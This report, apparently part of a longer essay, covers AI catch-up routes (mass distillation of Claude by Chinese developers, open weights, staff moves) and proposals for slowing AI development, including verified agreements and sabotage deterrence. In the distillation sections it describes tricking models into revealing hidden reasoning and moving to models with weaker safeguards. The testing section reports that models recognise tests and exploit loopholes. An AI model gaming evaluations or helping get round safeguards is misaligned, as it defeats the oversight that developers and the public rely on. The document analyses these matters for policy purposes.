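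Recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning is some of the most useful text for distillation, but some developers hide it. Anthropic, for example, shows customers only a summary. Lambert argues in *How distillation is used today* that answers without the reasoning would be very hard to train on, so distillers try to trick the teacher model into revealing it.

The student's developer also needs a trained base model to start from and still has a good deal of work to do after the copying. The teacher's answers cannot replace the student's own attempts in reinforcement learning, which take most of that stage's compute to produce.

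Distilling a model requires only an account, whereas stealing its weights requires a break-in. A stolen copy starts out with the model's trained refusals, but Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) warns that the company's safeguards do not transfer to a distilled model at all. If the developer withdraws the model, a distiller can no longer train on its outputs, while a thief keeps the copy.

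The law also treats the two differently. *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes Kevin Wolf, a former American export-control official, as saying that querying a model through an API "is not exporting the model". A bill to control remote access was still in committee in June 2026.

### The campaigns against American models

Anthropic does not sell access to its Claude models in China. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), it accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to get around this restriction and collect over 16 million exchanges, each a request and its answer. On 10 June, Anthropic wrote to two US senators about Alibaba. The letter described more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to Euronext's *Anthropic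 says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*.

By September, Anthropic's figures were much higher.

| Developer | Exchanges, February account | Exchanges, September account |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Not named | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
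| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure |

The two figures for Alibaba cover overlapping periods, so they should not be added together. Either the campaign grew sharply after 5 June or Anthropic later found traffic it had missed.

Some of this activity went beyond distillation. Alibaba also used Claude to help build the systems in which it trains its own models. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days and passed off the answers as those of its own model, Kimi. A developer that sells access to its best model can therefore directly speed up a rival's research and supply the rival's product.

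On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the American cybersecurity agency CISA published a joint advisory on Chinese companies' distillation of frontier AI models. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and said the campaigns had been running since at least late 2024. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the agencies called distillation the "critical core" of how these companies develop models. They thought the Chinese government was probably aware of it, but presented no direct evidence that the government had directed or coordinated the campaigns.

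None of the six companies answered requests for comment, and a Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). Foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning attributed China's progress to its own technological strength, and the ministry urged the United States to refrain from "unfounded accusations or smears" (AP, *China Stealing American AI?*, 2026).

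Anthropic competes with these companies and has asked Congress for tighter export controls on chips, so it gains if people believe its figures. Outsiders can't check them because only Anthropic has the records, but other American developers have made similar complaints. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* describes a letter to Congress from OpenAI and a Google report of a campaign that used over 100,000 prompts to copy Gemini's reasoning. It also notes that American developers face lawsuits for training on other people's work without permission, which may affect how much sympathy they deserve but doesn't change how quickly the lead shrinks.

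### How much the students gained

The clearest evidence of what distillation can do comes from DeepSeek, which openly used its own reasoning model, R1, to train several smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares their scores on AIME, a school mathematics competition, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Active parameters are the learned numbers a model uses for each piece of text.

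| Model | Active parameters | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

When DeepSeek distilled its own model, the largest student model came close to the teacher, but the smallest fell far short. The distillation took only about 4 billion tokens (words or parts of words). A company that distils a closed model would probably do worse with the same amount of text, because DeepSeek could read all of its own model's reasoning.

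The Chinese campaigns collected far more. Interconnects estimated the February total at 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. That is enough to meaningfully improve a model's later training. Lambert's team used 20 billion tokens of such data for its own open model, Olmo 3. He considered DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges too few to matter, but its July figure was 80 times higher.

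Volume is a crude measure, however, because training on a strong teacher model's answers can unexpectedly make a student model worse. Lambert doubted in February that distillation was crucial to the Chinese companies' results. He has since argued that distillation matters less and less, because reinforcement learning now accounts for more of a model's final ability. He thinks it helps most when a developer enters a new field and needs good examples to start from.

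According to SecureWorld, the American agencies said Moonshot had extracted data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but Lambert thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have had any real effect on Kimi K3. Both could be right if Moonshot collected the data but got little use out of it in time.

*Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* looked for traces of distillation in finished models by testing whether they were confused about their own identity and how closely their answers resembled those of other models. It found strong signs in most well-known models, but not in Claude, Gemini or ByteDance's Doubao. Resemblance does not show how much ability a model gained from distillation, but the result for Doubao suggests that a large Chinese developer can build a well-known model without copying much.

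The Chinese companies in question have perhaps a tenth of the compute of their American rivals. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation narrows this gap "several times" without closing it. A rough calculation, not taken from any published source, converts that guess into months. If a leader's compute quadruples each year and better algorithms halve the compute it needs every eight months, its effective compute doubles 3.5 times a year. Doubling the follower's effective compute is then equivalent to 3.4 months of the leader's progress, and multiplying it by five is equivalent to eight months.

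This is probably an overestimate, since Epoch warns that distilled models may do well on particular tests and worse in general. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has similarly said that their abilities may not hold up over time (Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026)). A few months is still a large part of the lag measured for Chinese open-weight models. If Lambert is right, the true figure may be only a few weeks.

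A distilled model can also sometimes overtake the model it learned from. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that because the Chinese distil American models, "they can never get ahead of us". Lambert disagrees, recalling that Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Claude Opus, partly because Anthropic had distilled it well from Opus. A developer that catches up by copying can also use its own ideas from then on.

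### Published research and public examples

Followers can learn much from what leaders publish, and even from seeing that something is possible. According to Epoch AI, a small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, although public information was limited. After OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, several developers followed with their own within months, some using several times less training compute.

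But copying an idea takes time. Even if a follower understood a new method the day the leader's model came out, it might need three months to train its own model with that method, and the leader would keep working in the meantime. MiniMax and Z.ai still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, which suggests that they can't learn what works just from other people's publications.

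Leaders learn from followers too. DeepSeek has published methods for making models cheaper to train and run, and American companies can use them. Epoch doubts that copying helps companies with little compute much more than it helps those with a lot. A leader that read everyone else's papers but published nothing would keep more of its lead, but other developers couldn't benefit from its safety research.

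### Staff who change employer

A developer can also lose its lead when staff leave to start a competitor. For example, Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, and five years later its models had caught up with OpenAI's. They took no weights with them, but they knew how to train large models and which ideas were worth pursuing. They also hoped to be more careful than OpenAI, so this route does not always favour the less careful developer.

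Engineers can also share what they know with companies abroad. Axios reports that American prosecutors accused Linwei Ding, a Google engineer convicted in January 2026, of sharing AI trade secrets with two Chinese companies. His case involved stolen files, but an engineer who takes only what they remember may not break any law.

Pay and working conditions currently favour the leaders. According to Epoch, junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for China's lower cost of living, and the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. A long pause could weaken this advantage if researchers who want to build new models left for a company that was still building them.

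### Open weights give everyone a later start

Developers can build on an open-weight model or train their own models on its outputs, so even newcomers can start only months behind the frontier. The company that released the model cannot take it back if it turns out to be dangerous.

Thinking Machines, an American company, used this route for its model Inkling. It trained the base model independently, then used text generated by Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5 to start the next stage of training, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. This was lawful, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid developers from using their models this way.

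Knowledge can pass down this chain even if the original developer blocks every fraudulent account. If the American agencies are right that Moonshot trained its Kimi models partly on answers from Claude and GPT, some of what Claude and GPT had learned could have reached Inkling without Thinking Machines breaking anyone's rules. Lambert adds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, and that open models may be easier to learn from because researchers can modify them.

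An open-weight release matters to a cautious leader mainly because it multiplies the number of developers the leader has to worry about. It matters less as help for the leader's nearest rival, which is probably ahead of the open models already. The leader could negotiate a slowdown with a rival company, but not with everyone who has downloaded the weights.

This route could become less useful if the strongest followers stopped publishing their weights. Epoch noted in April that Alibaba was moving towards closed releases. But companies often change course, and Baidu had moved towards open releases after DeepSeek's success. Weights already public will stay public whatever their developers decide later.

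### Releasing first without catching up

A less careful developer could cause a catastrophe without having the best model, by releasing a dangerous one before the leader has finished testing.

Suppose a leader finishes a dangerous model today and tests it for six months before release. Its researchers keep working on the next model during testing, so its four-month lead doesn't shrink. The follower can still release first, depending on how fast it works and how long it tests.

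| Follower | Releases a dangerous model | Compared with the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed, no testing | Month 4 | 2 months earlier |
| Full speed, one month of testing | Month 5 | 1 month earlier |
| Full speed, no testing, and a model one month less advanced is already dangerous | Month 3 | 3 months earlier |
| Half speed, no testing | Month 8 | 2 months later |

The leader releases a comparable model first only if its lead is more than r × (T − u) months, where T is the leader's testing time, u is the follower's testing time and r is the follower's speed. Against a full-speed rival that does no testing, the lead must be longer than the leader's whole testing period. Such a rival, seven weeks behind, would release its model more than four months before the leader.

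Careful developers may also have to test for longer, which would give developers that skip testing more time to catch up or deploy first. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that reliable testing before release had become harder, because models more often recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them.

Distillation could make the dangerous release happen sooner. Anthropic says its research found that a distilled model can gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects, because general reasoning carries over. If so, a follower's model could become dangerous while it still trailed the leader's in most other ways.

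The developer that releases first also gains customers, whose money pays for chips and staff. Suppose a follower working at full speed matches the leader's pace, and this revenue makes it 10% faster. It would then close a four-month gap in 40 months, or in 20 months if losing those customers also slowed the leader by 10%. These figures are illustrative, but they suggest that early sales would take years to erase a lead unless the sums were large.

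User data may help the follower sooner. According to Lambert, good prompts are often the hardest part of a distillation dataset to get, and customers supply them for free. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered a free trial of its MiMo-V2-Pro model partly to collect prompts. Xiaomi recorded its users' sessions and ran them through Claude to produce training data, and most of this traffic began just as the trial was ending.

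A careless release may also lead other developers to relax their own requirements, as OpenAI's rules allow it to do. A leader halfway through a six-month test may struggle to justify the remaining three months to customers who can already buy something similar elsewhere.

### Whether to withhold a model

A developer can protect a model from distillation by not selling access to it, but that protection starts to fail once sales begin. In an earlier campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of Anthropic releasing it. If a leading developer tests a model privately for six months, distillers have to wait those six months too, so in this respect caution also serves the developer's own interest.

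In 2026, Anthropic kept Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 from the general public, and by September it had seen no attempts to distil them. It sold the related model Fable with stronger safeguards against misuse for hacking. Z.ai tried to extract Fable's hacking skills but gave up, then turned to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model because its staff thought those models had weaker safeguards.

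Withholding a model therefore protects less of the lead when weaker models remain on sale or when competitors do not withhold theirs. Anthropic told the senators that distillation from its public models would still help China reach the abilities of Mythos Preview sooner. Unauthorized users can also gain access to a restricted model, as happened with Mythos Preview.

Governments may make the decision for the company. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* reports that Fable 5 came under restrictions on 12 June. Osmonbekov wrote later that month that export controls limited foreign access to Mythos and Fable. By September, Anthropic was calling Fable its most capable generally available model.

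The main cost of withholding the best model and selling only the second-best is lost income, which leaves a company less money for chips, including those it needs for safety research. Lambert expects no leading company to stop selling API access to its models soon. Selling a model also carries a financial risk, since distilled copies could undercut it. Jay Ritter, an expert on stock-market listings, told Fortune that this threat to profits would probably matter most to investors in Anthropic. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at PitchBook, thought businesses would still prefer the original because they do not yet trust Chinese models.

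Outsiders also learn less about a model that stays inside the company. Millions of users find faults that testers miss, and independent researchers cannot study a model without access to it. A developer could give selected evaluators access without selling the model, which would preserve some scrutiny but bring in little money. Hiding a model's reasoning has a similar trade-off because it makes it harder both to distill the model and to check how it reached an answer.

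A company can withhold its best model and still use it to speed up its own research. Epoch expects this to widen the gap over the next few years between developers with a lot of compute and those with little. A wider gap would give a cautious leader more time, but outsiders would find it hard to tell a cautious leader from a careless one that was advancing quickly in private.

Withholding access would also hurt some followers more than others. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing access would be a temporary setback for the companies that rely on it. Small independent developers would suffer most, while companies such as ByteDance and Xiaomi have plenty of data from their own products.

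### Which routes cost the leader most?

The order in the table is a judgement based on how much of the lead each route removes and how quickly. Weight theft would rank near the top because it removes almost the whole lead within weeks.

| Route | Lead it removes | How fast | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early release by a rival | All of the lead in deployment, but little of the lead in capability at first | As soon as the rival reaches a dangerous level | Arithmetic; the rival's speed and testing time are assumptions |
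| Open-weight release | All but about four to seven months, for anyone further behind than that | At once, and permanently | Measured lags between models |
| Distillation | From a few weeks to several months | Months of collection and training | Judgement; experts disagree |
| Published research and public examples | Much of the advantage of a new method | About four to seven months in the known cases | A few examples; the overall effect is a judgement |
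| Staff who change employer | Anything from very little to the whole lead | Usually a year or more | Judgement from individual cases |

Which route matters most depends on the follower. An American company seven weeks behind gains little from open weights or distillation, and it is most dangerous to a cautious leader if it tests less. For a Chinese developer with a tenth of the leader's compute, distillation may matter most. A group with no frontier model benefits most from open weights.

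## Can cautious developers gain time without staying ahead?

A lead only postpones the danger from careless rivals, because they will eventually catch up if the leader pauses for safety. Before then, the leader has to change what its rivals can do or want to do. Otherwise, developers need another way to gain time for safety, such as an agreement to slow down together.

### What a leader could do before its lead ends

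Karnofsky's proposals for Magma, such as patching security holes and helping governments detect dangerous projects, would mostly reduce the harm that carelessly developed AI could do. Greenblatt and Larsen's roadmap aims for a point at which the leading developer no longer has to fear its rivals. It outlines four end states in which nobody creates a misaligned superintelligence.

| End state | What it requires | Main danger |
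|---|---|---|
| Share a safety method | A method that keeps working as AI improves, and is cheap enough for rivals in a hurry to use | Rivals apply it badly or not at all |
| Outrun everyone | Precautions that barely slow the leader | The leader cuts safety to stay in front, and ends up dominating everyone else |
| Stop rivals by regulation | A government willing to bar rivals or make them use the safe method | The leader writes rules that protect itself, and foreign developers ignore them |
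| Stop rivals by sabotage | The ability to disable rival projects | Retaliation, war, or a company that answers to nobody |

Which of these options is possible depends largely on how much the safe method slows a developer down. If it slows developers by a few per cent, rivals might well adopt it. If it halves their speed, rivals in a hurry will refuse it and a leader that uses it will struggle to stay ahead, which leaves only regulation and sabotage.

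Sabotage could mean hacking rival projects or planting secret loyalties in their AI systems. The roadmap's list also includes taking over the world, for example by building a private military. A company that could stop every rival this way could probably also stop a government from correcting the company's mistakes. Alignment does not remove this danger, because an AI that reliably obeys its owners is a better tool for seizing power than one that doesn't. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo ranks concentration of power as the second-biggest problem of superintelligence, after loss of control. Karnofsky's uses give one company less power, though a system that finds security holes to patch them can also exploit them.

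The roadmap also discusses a company that gives up its lead on purpose. It would stop making its systems more capable, let others overtake it, put everything into safety research and give the results to whoever is in front. This would show governments and rivals that its worries were sincere. Greenblatt and Larsen doubt that any chief executive would allow it. A company could object that its rivals would ignore the research, but Greenblatt and Larsen warn that this argument may be self-serving. They think people may look back on giving up the lead as the obviously right choice.

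### Racing and cooperating compared

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that a race to AGI is not in the interest of even the country most likely to win it. They grant that AGI may arrive soon and that whoever controls it may gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to dominate everyone else. They describe two countries that each choose whether to race, and adjust the payoffs as their argument proceeds. The table gives one country's payoff in each situation.

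| Stage of the argument | Both hold back | It races alone | It holds back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| After doubting that the winner could dominate | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| After counting the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The top row is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, yet both would prefer that neither raced. The bottom row is a stag hunt, where each country does best by cooperating if it expects the other to cooperate.

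The change depends on the last step. In the third row, a country that races never does worse than one that holds back, and does better if its rival races, so a nervous government would still race. Even with the numbers in the bottom row, holding back is the better bet only if the chance that the rival also holds back is above one in three.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend only the order of the payoffs to matter, and changing the numbers can change when a country should hold back. If being dominated by a rival counted as −5 instead of 0, a country would need to be more than 75 per cent confident that its rival would hold back before doing so itself. If a race between both countries counted as −3, worse than domination at 0, it should hold back whatever its rival did. So two people can agree on the structure of this game but disagree about racing because one fears losing more and the other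 fears the race more.

Their argument that a race is dangerous includes risks besides misalignment. A government could misuse an AGI that obeyed it perfectly, and a country that expected to lose the race might start a war first. AI that could locate nuclear submarines might make each side fear losing its ability to retaliate. Better alignment research would not solve these problems, and the legislation and diplomacy that might help are hard to speed up.

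A race also weakens safety research. A test that shows a model is dangerous is of little use to a developer that would fall too far behind if it stopped. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study and use each generation of AI before the next one replaces it.

### Could anyone win a decisive lead, or keep it?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that being first would let a developer dominate. It might need to be far ahead, and followers can often catch up more easily than leaders can advance. States can already steal weights, so a rival with the skill to use them could keep closing the gap. If theft failed, a country that expected to be dominated might sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres.

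If each AI system quickly built a better one, a huge gap could still open between developers, but it would also be more likely that nobody controlled the resulting systems. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider none of these points conclusive, since AI might also improve defence against hackers.

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, uses similar reasoning to argue that governments should not drop safety rules to stay ahead. He cites a performance gap between American and Chinese systems that shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months. Those figures are old, but more recent comparisons still put the gap in time at months.

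These doubts count more against plans to outrun or overpower everyone than against a company that wants six months to test its model, because such a company doesn't need to dominate anyone. If a small lead brings no decisive power, rivals who are behind also have less reason to panic. The company would still need a way to deal with them when the six months ended.

### If rivals refuse or cheat

The hardest objection to cooperation is that a rival may refuse, or may agree and then cheat. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. They think such certainty is unrealistic, and that a country's own racing makes its rival more likely to race. Writing in 2025, they saw few signs of an all-out race: governments were investing little in frontier AI, researchers still moved between countries, and many developers published their weights.

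Chan (2026) gives some support to this view of China, telling a committee of the US House of Representatives that Chinese policymakers aim to use AI throughout the economy and that AGI is not their goal. But companies can race when their government does not, and Chinese developers have copied from Claude on a scale that suggests they want to keep up. A government's aims could also change once it saw what the best systems could do. Cheating would then bring the greatest advantage, so an agreement that relied on present intentions could fail when it mattered.

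### A slowdown that each side can check

The AI Futures Project designed the agreement in *AI 2040* for two governments that expect each other to cheat. According to *Introducing Plan A*, an essay by a contributor to the scenario, the United States and China would jointly control the supply of new AI chips. Few companies design these chips and few factories make them, which makes the supply easier to control. The governments would trace existing chips through sales records and move them to licensed data centres, where each side's auditors could check what the other's machines were doing.

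Other countries that have major AI programmes or help supply chips would join later. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* puts the cost of the first monitoring equipment at less than $10 billion, plus up to 1 per cent of the cost of each new data centre. The equipment does not exist yet and would take one or two years to develop.

Both countries would then raise a shared limit on AI capability at the same rate, pausing in the mid-2030s when AI roughly matched the best human experts. Companies would publish their research. Kokotajlo told Axios that they should be open about "everything but the model weights", so that outsiders could check their work. This openness would also make it harder for a company to build a secret lead.

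The plan's designers expect to trace 98.5 per cent of chips. They assume that China hides the rest and uses them to train the most dangerous AI it can, and they estimate that China would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage this way. The plan is therefore to solve alignment within a decade or two. Treaties also tend to lapse, and better chips and methods may eventually let people train dangerous AI on equipment small enough to hide.

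The figure of 98.5 per cent looks optimistic for China. If the country has about 2 million H100-equivalents, the hidden 1.5 per cent would be 30,000. Epoch AI's estimates of how many were smuggled in by the end of 2025 differ by 1.3 million, more than 40 times that number. Inspectors inside China could narrow that range a good deal, particularly as large data centres are hard to hide. But smugglers are unlikely to have left complete sales records, and China would have to admit to holding chips it was not supposed to have.

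A slowdown could also make a later race worse. The world would keep building chips during the slowdown, so if the agreement collapsed, countries might resume the race with ten or even a hundred times as much compute. To limit this risk, the plan would make the new data centres easy to destroy. Each side could hold an off switch for the other's, or the United States could build in Mongolia and China could build in Canada, where a rival could destroy the machines without attacking its opponent's territory.

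In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that verification does not settle who leads. China might accept the plan because its companies would learn American methods and catch up, but the United States would probably reject it for the same reason. If the deal preserved a decisive American advantage, China would see it as containment. *Introducing Plan A* partly confirms this difficulty by arguing that China would agree because it is losing and would benefit from an enforced tie.

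This objection is serious but not decisive. An American government might accept a tie if it thought that winning the race would probably mean losing control of AI. Kokotajlo now suggests that the United States regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, which would put the United States at less of a disadvantage than it seems if Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress. His group puts the chance of something like the plan happening at 5 to 20 per cent, and he thinks it would still carry a roughly 15 per cent risk of total catastrophe.

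### Amodei's three steps

In 2025 Amodei hoped that democracies could use part of their lead to work on safety. In September 2026 he went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), calling on AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing the risks can keep up. He does not want them to stop training. The Indian Express article *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his hope that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

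| Step | Who must agree | How others would notice cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators work inside each company | Each company, by itself | Evaluators have access like an employee's, check training as well as finished models, and report incidents |
| Companies in democracies set common standards and limits on progress | The leading companies, with government help | The same evaluators, if companies let them report on compliance |
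| Democracies coordinate with authoritarian governments | The United States, China and others | Would need checks between countries, as in *AI 2040* |

Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step without waiting for anyone else. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same. Evaluators could help with a weakness in Anthropic's own rules, which promise a delay only if the company has clear evidence about its competitors. If the evaluators at OpenAI confirmed that it had no comparable model, Anthropic would have that evidence. But companies would have to let evaluators share findings with a competitor, which is a much bigger concession than giving them access.

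The second step has legal problems too. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to limit what they produce. Elon Musk, who also endorsed the call to pace the frontier, thought research was unlikely to slow but said companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. An agreement to do so would delay dangerous releases, but a company could still develop new capabilities quickly in private.

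Amodei also insists that China must not overtake democracies, and wants tighter limits on its access to chips and better protection against theft and distillation. Whether democracies could then gain an extra year depends on how fast China advances. Suppose their leading companies are seven months ahead of China and jointly want to give up 12 months of progress.

- If China moves at half their ordinary speed, they can stop completely for a year and still be one month ahead.
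- If it moves at 80 per cent of their speed, they have to spread the delay over at least 25 months, working at about half speed.
- If it moves at full speed, they cannot do it without falling behind.

So Amodei's plan replaces one company's lead over another with a lead held by a group of countries. It still requires a lead unless the third step works.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that competition makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to go public, so a slowdown that froze companies in their current places would suit it well. This conflict of interest is a reason to give governments or independent bodies the final say over the limits, but it does not show that slowing down is wrong.

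Amodei also says a company can influence others by example. As quoted in thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and he says those companies often become much more interested in the practice. He also says Anthropic has at times given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. thezvi thinks Anthropic's record is mixed and its standards are still far too low. He adds that a company can set an example from second place, so this kind of influence is not a good reason to race for first.

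### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect voluntary pauses and treaties without verification to fail, because militaries want the capabilities that would trigger a pause. They argue that fear of sabotage can delay development instead. If a country tried to build AI that would let it dominate others, its rivals would disable the project before it was finished. Knowing this, each country would hold back. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear war.

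A rival could start by spying on a developer's messages, then secretly interfere with its training runs. If that failed, it could openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, bomb the data centre itself. Building a large data centre underground to protect it would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and the whole project could cost several hundred billion dollars. Saboteurs could also strike during construction.

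Hendrycks and colleagues think countries would have to work to maintain this balance. They want countries to make clear in advance which projects they would attack and how, build data centres far from cities, and allow inspections so that nobody attacks an ordinary commercial service by mistake. AI systems might one day inspect sites and report only whether each one was following the rules. Hendrycks and colleagues intend the standoff to last until countries can verify an agreement, rather than for decades.

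Deterrence would not require a cautious developer to be ahead, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that it would be stable. Better algorithms and chips would keep appearing whatever happened to the largest data centres, so the threat of attack could slow progress but not stop it permanently. Cyberattacks have rarely done severe damage to a chosen target, even in wars between skilled opponents. If AI made data centres harder to hack, missiles might be the only option left, and bad intelligence could lead a government to hit the wrong building. Countries might also train AI to fight their rivals' AI, and that training could make the AI more inclined to seek power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave open whether deterrence is worth these risks, since a race could also lead to war.

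The idea also depends on secure weights. Sabotage can ruin a training run or a data centre, but it does not destroy a finished model if someone has a copy elsewhere. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves put the theft of weights on the same level of escalation as secret interference with training. A country could copy a leader's newest model and then spoil the leader's next training run. It would end up ahead, and sabotage meant to prevent domination would have helped it to dominate.

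Stronger security would make theft harder, but it would also keep out the spies and saboteurs on whom peaceful deterrence relies. At the highest security level, a rival might be unable to tell what a project was doing or to stop it quietly. Inspections would then have to provide the information that spies no longer could. Deterrence therefore works best alongside an agreement and is a weak substitute for one.

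### What governments had agreed by the end of 2026

Governments have taken only small steps towards any of this. The Associated Press reported that on 29 September, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. An outside auditor is a little like Amodei's evaluators, but Gan pointed out that the accord leaves companies free to develop AI as fast as they like.

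Four days earlier, after Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on superintelligence, with another exchange due by November. China calls it simply the China-US AI dialogue, according to Reuters. The channel could stop one country from mistaking an accident for an attack. As announced, it does not limit development or let either country inspect the other's data centres.

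The dialogue can build on existing unofficial talks about AI. Tsinghua University's CISS, a research centre on international security, has held 14 rounds with the American Brookings Institution since October 2019. They have worked on shared definitions of AI terms, which negotiators would need before they could agree on what to limit.

Neither the US nor the Chinese government has endorsed a slowdown. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected Amodei's proposal because "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called it an attempt to hold back China and preserve American dominance. Amodei's support for tighter chip controls makes that charge easy to make and may make China less likely to agree to his third step, even though the controls gain time if there is no agreement.

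In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for legislation and listed steps Anthropic had taken voluntarily to follow them. According to thezvi, Amodei presents the principles as a minimum and opposes a broad federal ban on state AI laws. A law that slowed all American companies equally would keep a cautious company from falling behind its nearest rivals.

### Stolen and hidden weights under an agreement

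Inspectors can look for large numbers of chips, which need buildings, power and cooling, but they cannot look for model weights the same way because weights fit on a disk. An agreement to slow down therefore has to limit what anyone could do with a hidden copy of the weights.

A government that wanted to cheat could copy the weights of its own companies' best models before the models moved into inspected data centres, without stealing anything from its rival. Security therefore has to guard against the model's owner, with help from the other side's auditors. The *AI 2040* plan has guards search people for storage devices as they leave, and limits the data centres' connections so tightly that sending out the weights would take decades.

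It would be hard to run a public service under that limit. For a ten-terabyte model to take 20 years to copy, a data centre could send out only about 1.4 gigabytes a day, or roughly 230 million words. The busy service in the earlier example needed more than 400 times as much. A company could spread its customers over many sites, but each site would hold another copy of the model that someone could steal.

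How useful a copy was to a cheat would depend on how many chips it managed to hide. If China concealed 30,000 H100-equivalents, it would have about 2 per cent of OpenAI's 2025 compute. On the two assumptions used earlier about how research speed depends on compute, a hidden project would move at 2 to 13 per cent of a leading company's ordinary speed. In ten years, it would make two to 16 months of ordinary progress beyond the model it started with.

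That might be harmless if the agreement had stopped AI well short of a dangerous level. But if it had paused AI at the level of the best human experts, as *AI 2040* proposes, the hidden copy would already be an expert researcher, and a few months of progress might be enough. The estimate that a hidden project would take more than a decade to become decisive is therefore most reliable early in the agreement and least reliable after each rise in the shared limit.

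Weights also make it harder to undo the agreement's effects if it fails. The two countries could return compute roughly to its old level by destroying every data centre built since they signed. But the models trained there would survive on any hidden disk, and the published research would remain widely available. A new race would start with better AI than the old one had, and whoever had kept the best model would start ahead.
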